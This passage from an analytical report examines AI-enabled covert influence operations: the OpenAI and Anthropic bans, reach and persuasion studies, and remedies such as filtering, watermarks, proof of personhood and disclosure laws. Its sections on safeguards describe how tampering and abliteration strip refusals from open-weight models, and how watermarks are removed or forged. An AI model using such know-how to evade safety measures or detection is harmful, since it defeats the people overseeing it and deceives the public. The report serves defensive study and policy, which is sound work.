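Other operators have kept using hosted chatbots, although the provider can read what they type and ban them. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes both cases in detail.

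The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. The reports gave the company an unusually full view of the operation. They described a research platform in Latin America, which the operators appear to have controlled through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The platform's local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group.

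The operators also claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged email from the education authorities, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to the controversial nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

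The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under seven fake bylines. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, said AI had helped the writers produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The writers needed fluent, conventional English, which post-training already provides, so they had no need for an uncensored model or a casual style.

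A provider can also notice contradictions that readers never see. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese but asked for posts in which they posed as Americans from various backgrounds and attacked the building of data centres in the United States. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI found it ironic that the operators had used an American model to criticise American AI, and said that it could not determine why they had done so. They may have cared more about convenience than secrecy.

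*Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* (Bezhan, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Anthropic stopped Iranian attempts to use its models for state propaganda. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian propagandists turned to Claude for help with planning the funeral of the Supreme Leader and with writing down the principles that guide their influence campaigns. Much of what hosted models do for such groups is therefore ordinary office work that never appears in online discussions, so forums cannot detect it.

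### How far the content spread

OpenAI rates operations on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means an operation stayed on one platform, with little or no sign that real people spread its content. Higher categories mean it spread further. The table shows ratings for several operations that used OpenAI's models.

| Operation | Main activity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts, 2025 | Tweets from people posing as Latinos | 1 |
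| Chinese campaign on data centres, 2026 | Posts from people posing as Americans | 1 |
| Iranian commenting, 2026 | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| Iranian articles, 2026 | Articles under fake bylines | 4 |
| Russian operation, 2026 | Front think tank and forged messages | 5 |

The Iranian group in the third and fourth rows is especially informative because the same operators used the same company's models to write both articles and comments. The articles spread much further than the comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI says the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years show the same pattern, and that content in real media outlets tends to reach further than posts from fake accounts.

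Individual posts can reach very few people. Typical tweets from the Iranian operation STORM-2035 in 2025 received 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI (2025). A year earlier, Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, saw distribution rather than writing text as the main obstacle for such operations.

The problem of low engagement also predates language models. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six fake networks that Twitter connected to China and Iran before the American midterm elections of 2022. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. DiResta therefore warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. A language model makes it easier to produce tweets on that scale, but it doesn't give people a reason to read them.

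Planted stories can do much better. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill and Patrick Warren, the hub's other director, explained how they had measured the spread of 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, which researchers have linked closely to CopyCop. One claimed that Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Because almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, Linvill and Warren could estimate the story's reach by counting posts:

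share of the conversation = posts on X that mention Zelenskyy and the story's keyword / all posts on X that mention Zelenskyy

The share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8% in the week afterwards. The count includes posts that mock or debunk a story as well as those that repeat it, and it doesn't show that anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy changed. Linvill said that changing opinions was not necessarily the aim. If a campaign changes what people talk about, politicians may conclude that the public cares about the subject.

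The campaign relied on influencers to bring the stories to communities inclined to believe them, and ordinary users then repeated the stories. The study did not test whether a language model helped. People who share the Cartier story out of belief are not bots, so even a perfect bot detector would miss most of this stage. Recorded Future (2026) reached a related conclusion about Iran, finding that AI had almost certainly improved the state's tactics without changing its underlying strategy.

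### Whether the comments change minds

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the subject and prepared in advance. They were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

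A forum bot would struggle to use this advantage, because it seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A persona instruction that makes a bot write like a casual forum user also keeps it brief. The 38-word dishwasher reply has room for one piece of advice, and a political comment of that length could fit perhaps one argument.

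Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion over a longer period. Of 3,160 participants, some used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, in some cases followed by a single conversation in which the model openly tried to persuade them. Kalla measured the effects in standard deviations:

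effect = difference in average attitude / standard deviation of attitudes

Eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034, while the single open conversation had an effect of 0.36, more than ten times as large. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The policy may have come up only rarely in the covert conversations, which could explain much of the gap. But most people also come across political bots this way, through a passing remark in a discussion they joined for another reason. Kalla concludes that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies.

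The Zurich results seem to contradict this, since brief encounters with covert bots apparently changed many people's views. But those bots posted on r/changemyview, which attracts people who have asked to hear the other side and will read a long answer. They are more like Kalla's participants in the open conversation than like someone scrolling past a comment on X.

Other writers have noticed the gap between experimental results and real-world influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, saying that success in studies does not carry over to the real world. DiResta, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, is more cautious, holding that AI can increase the quantity and quality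 of influence campaigns but that their effect on public opinion remains an open question. This position is easier to defend than Tadepalli's denial, because a campaign that changed minds without being noticed would leave no evidence of its success.

### Which campaigns become known

People can study only the campaigns that someone has discovered, and those are likely to be clumsier than the rest. Suppose there are C crude campaigns and S careful ones, and that investigators discover a share r of the crude ones and a share q of the careful ones. Then:

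share of known campaigns that are crude = Cr / (Cr + Sq)

If investigators discovered 60 of 100 crude campaigns and 5 of 100 careful ones, about 92% of the campaigns they knew of would be crude, even though only half of all campaigns were. The crudeness of the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe is therefore weak evidence about how sophisticated such campaigns usually are.

How a campaign is discovered also affects which models appear in the record. All 30 of the operations OpenAI has exposed used its own models, because those are the ones it can monitor. No company can monitor a model running on an operator's own computer in the same way. The record therefore probably undercounts campaigns that use uncensored open-weight models.

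Some evidence comes from leaks rather than detection. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which a security researcher had sent them. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) linked the company's AI platform to the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and presented such tools as a new instrument of state power. GoLaxy denied the findings, as Defense One (2025) reported, but removed references to its work with the Chinese government from its website. Such documents can show what a company offers its clients, but not how many accounts it ran or whether anyone believed those accounts.

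Independent researchers also depend on platforms for much of their evidence. A platform can see IP addresses, login patterns and devices, while researchers can compare activity across several platforms. DiResta, who once analysed takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that platforms often used to give researchers data from accounts they had removed, which let the researchers check who was responsible for the accounts and whether anyone had paid attention to them.

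In August 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years, of a suspected Chinese bot farm with about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had been posting about American AI and energy policy. The number of accounts alone doesn't measure how many people read those posts.

The selection's effect on estimates of impact is less clear. Careful campaigns may be harder to find and more effective, in which case the known cases understate how effective bots are. But campaigns that reach millions of people also attract journalists and investigators, so the undiscovered ones may mostly have few readers.

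An experiment with planted accounts avoids part of this problem because the researchers know which accounts are theirs and can count how many the platform catches. The Zurich team had that information for r/changemyview. A study that used it, with the platform's agreement and the users' consent, could estimate how many bots go undetected, which no collection of exposed campaigns can do.

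## What could limit the misuse, and at what cost

Safeguards inside a model and takedowns of uncensored copies limit what a model will write but not how casually it can write, so they would do little against a bot whose comments look harmless. Platforms can do more because they can act against accounts regardless of how the writing sounds. But the strictest account checks would also affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

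### Safeguards that resist removal

Developers can't stop people from editing a downloaded model. They can try to make its refusals harder to remove, but so far this has mostly failed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but in other researchers' tests even the best fail after several hundred steps of training. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

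In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that has lost its general abilities isn't much use to an attacker. They scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including five with published defences built in, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

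Filtering the training data works better for some dangers. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless. Filtering kept the models' knowledge of the subject low even after 10,000 steps of further training on it, and did not reduce their unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

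*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also considers filtering the safer option while robust post-training safeguards are lacking. But filtering seems to remove knowledge without removing behavioural tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not reliably safer. They suspect this is because technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

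A newer idea is to accept that people will remove a model's refusals, and to make its answers unreliable when they do. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone abliterates them, and then to give plausible but wrong answers to hazardous requests. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of the answers after abliteration contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. Asking the same question many times sometimes recovered a correct answer. The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the model is already public.

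### Why perfect safeguards would leave style alone

Even if all these defences worked and nobody could remove a model's refusals, an operator could still ask the official model for a casual comment about a dishwasher. The request is harmless, and official models follow it. The casual tweets by GPT-4o, the Turing test results and the comments on r/changemyview all came from models that nobody had uncensored.

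A developer could train a model to refuse casual writing, but this would block too many legitimate uses, such as writing believable dialogue for a novel or drafting a text message to a friend. Filtering casual writing out of the training data would discard a large part of the web and probably make the model worse at understanding ordinary users. Filtering might not even work, because style, like toxicity, appears throughout the data and requires no special knowledge.

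Refusals can still hinder a campaign that needs threats or abuse, or whose operator openly asks for propaganda. But a request for a single comment usually contains no sign that the comment will appear under a false name alongside hundreds of others.

### Taking down uncensored models

Hosting sites can remove uncensored models, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist because other people repackage them in different formats and store them under other accounts and on separate sites. After 10a Labs finished collecting data for its survey, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies, so acting against such accounts would have more effect than acting against the many people who make the original uncensored models. But it wouldn't stop anyone from uncensoring an official model again.

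Hugging Face's standard for removing models is unclear. According to Stokel-Walker, it bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator remained available, though users had to accept conditions to download it. The company didn't explain why it treated the two differently. Such a rule is even harder to apply to a general-purpose uncensored model, because nothing about the model shows that someone will use it to run fake accounts.

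A purge of image models gives some idea of what a broader ban might achieve. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them. The ban didn't eliminate the models, but the copies 404 Media found amount to at most about a tenth of those deleted, and anyone who didn't know about the website would have struggled to find them.

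Takedowns of uncensored models can deter casual users. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everyone. A state-backed group or a company with thousands of accounts would be determined enough to remove the safeguards itself. Takedowns would also affect some legitimate users, such as the Swiss court that needs summaries of violent crimes. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives the further examples of security researchers and police forces that simulate possible attacks.

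### Marks hidden in the text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide all possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red". It then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count:

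z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Unmarked text is about half green, so its z is usually close to 0. If a watermark raises the green share to 65%, a text of 200 tokens has a z of about 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. A comment of 40 tokens has a z of only 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked comments would score at least as high. Even a working watermark is therefore weak evidence on a forum where most comments are short.

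The larger problem is that this pattern comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the weights. A company can add it to everything its hosted service writes, but people who run a model themselves can use software that leaves it out, as Casper and colleagues point out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, add that simple editing can remove or degrade watermarks, and that people can forge them. A forger could make a person's writing look like a machine's. And if only hosted services mark their text, readers can't tell from the lack of a mark whether a person wrote a comment.

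Developers can also build marks into the weights, where they are harder to remove. Some marks are unusual behaviours that identify the model, and others are patterns in the parameters. Both can help investigators trace a model's origin if they have a copy of it, but a moderator usually has only the comments. Bengio and colleagues warn that tracking models too broadly could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and private use.

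One experiment in *Fool's Gold* suggests a way to mark uncensored copies specifically. Russinovich trained a model to write a harmless marker in response to certain prompts, but only if the model had been abliterated. The marker appeared in 0.55% of the intact model's responses and 99.98% of the abliterated model's. Russinovich used it to study how the defence works, not to identify bots. An operator could easily delete a visible marker, and nobody has shown that a subtle one would survive in short comments. The idea is still interesting because no other safeguard described here links the removal of refusals to detection.

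### What platforms can do

Schroeder and colleagues are more concerned about "swarms" than single bots. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied language and adapt to the responses they get. Their main worry is false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it independently, so a hundred accounts under one operator can mislead them even if each comment is unremarkable. The paper is a forecast, and the researchers acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had little reach. In that operation, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and no effect on opinions or turnout was detected. But they argue that AI removes some of the limits of operations that depended on human labour.

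Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan constantly for suspicious coordination and let outsiders audit the results. One advantage is that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. But real grassroots campaigns also produce bursts of similar posts, and operators can learn to imitate them. Platforms would have to keep retraining their detectors, perhaps on simulated swarms, as the researchers suggest. They also want companies to disclose when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes.

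Platforms may not do this voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues propose excluding noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They also acknowledge that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

Simpler measures make accounts harder or more expensive to run. Many forums restrict posting by new accounts, which slows down operators but also turns away genuine newcomers, and an operator can buy older accounts. A fee of one dollar per account would have a similar effect. A person with one account would pay a dollar, while a company that wanted 10,000 accounts, as IntelEye did, would pay $10,000. That amount might stop a spammer but probably not a government.

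By late 2026, large platforms had adopted some of these measures. X lets operators label their accounts as automated. Meta labels some AI-generated images, video and audio, but not written comments. Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would label automated accounts and require only accounts that behave suspiciously to confirm that a person is behind them. Labels are useful for bots that are run openly, such as those that post weather warnings. Someone running a covert bot won't label it, so the platform can label it only after finding it by other means.

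### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood would avoid the need to judge text. In its most private form, an issuer checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The person can then prove to a forum that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a code that is the same each time that person uses the site but different on every other site. The forum can therefore limit each person to one account without learning their name or linking their accounts across sites.

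Verifying that each account belongs to a real person would make it much harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts, but it wouldn't show who writes the comments. A verified person can paste in a model's text, sell the credential or lose the account to a hacker. Schroeder and colleagues call such checks "no panacea". Millions of people have no identity documents, and face or iris scans create privacy risks.

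Checks that record people's real names are more dangerous. Dissidents and whistleblowers may lose their jobs or their freedom if someone links a comment to them, and a company that promises to keep the records safe may still expose them if its security is poor. From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. Its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it restricted anonymous speech without clearly reducing illegal posts.

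Schroeder and colleagues favour letting people post anonymously after verification, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. That is a reasonable compromise if the issuer can't trace the credential. But users have to trust that it can't, and where the government issues the credentials, the people who most need anonymity have little reason to trust it. A forum could reduce the harm by requiring verification only from suspicious accounts, but people its detector wrongly flagged would still have to verify.

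### Disclosure laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable way. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

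The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so publishing a system freely doesn't remove these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fine matters much more to a company that sells a chatbot in Europe than to an anonymous person who has downloaded an uncensored model and switched off the watermark.

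California's law on bots, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in California about what they are reading in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only on sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. Undisclosed bots that praised kitchen knives to sell them could break it. The bots on r/changemyview probably wouldn't have broken it, because they were trying to change opinions on many subjects, not to win votes or sales. Maine passed a law in 2025 that covers chatbots in commerce.

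State AI laws may not last. A draft US Senate bill would override them and place a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of these laws can be enforced until someone identifies the operator. Iranian operators who pose as Americans won't comply with a disclosure rule, and a California court can't easily reach them. Disclosure laws are more likely to affect marketing firms and companies that sell influence campaigns, because these have offices, bank accounts and clients. The laws also give platforms a clearer basis for banning undisclosed bots.

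### Whether to restrict open weights

The same Senate draft would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. A bill from other American lawmakers, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would instead promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

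People who want tighter control worry about serious harms. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. NPR describes an April 2026 demonstration of abliterated models that alarmed members of Congress, one of whom warned about weapons of mass destruction. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that it hosts, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can look for problems before the last, irreversible step.

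Defenders of open weights also have strong arguments. The Swiss court can process confidential files on its own computers instead of sending them to a company. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Much of the research on detection also depends on open weights. Pagan and colleagues needed them to compare nine models' replies, and detectors such as Binoculars rely on open models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a widely used abliteration tool, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He is working to keep his tool available even if hosting sites remove abliterated models.

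Andrew Arditi, whose research abliteration is based on, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

Restricting future open-weight releases might be justified by the risk of weapons or hacking, but the case is weaker for bots in online discussions. Writing a believable comment doesn't take a leading model, and the uncensored copies of Llama 3 that political networks used in 2024 will still work after any new law. Operators can also get casual comments from hosted models.
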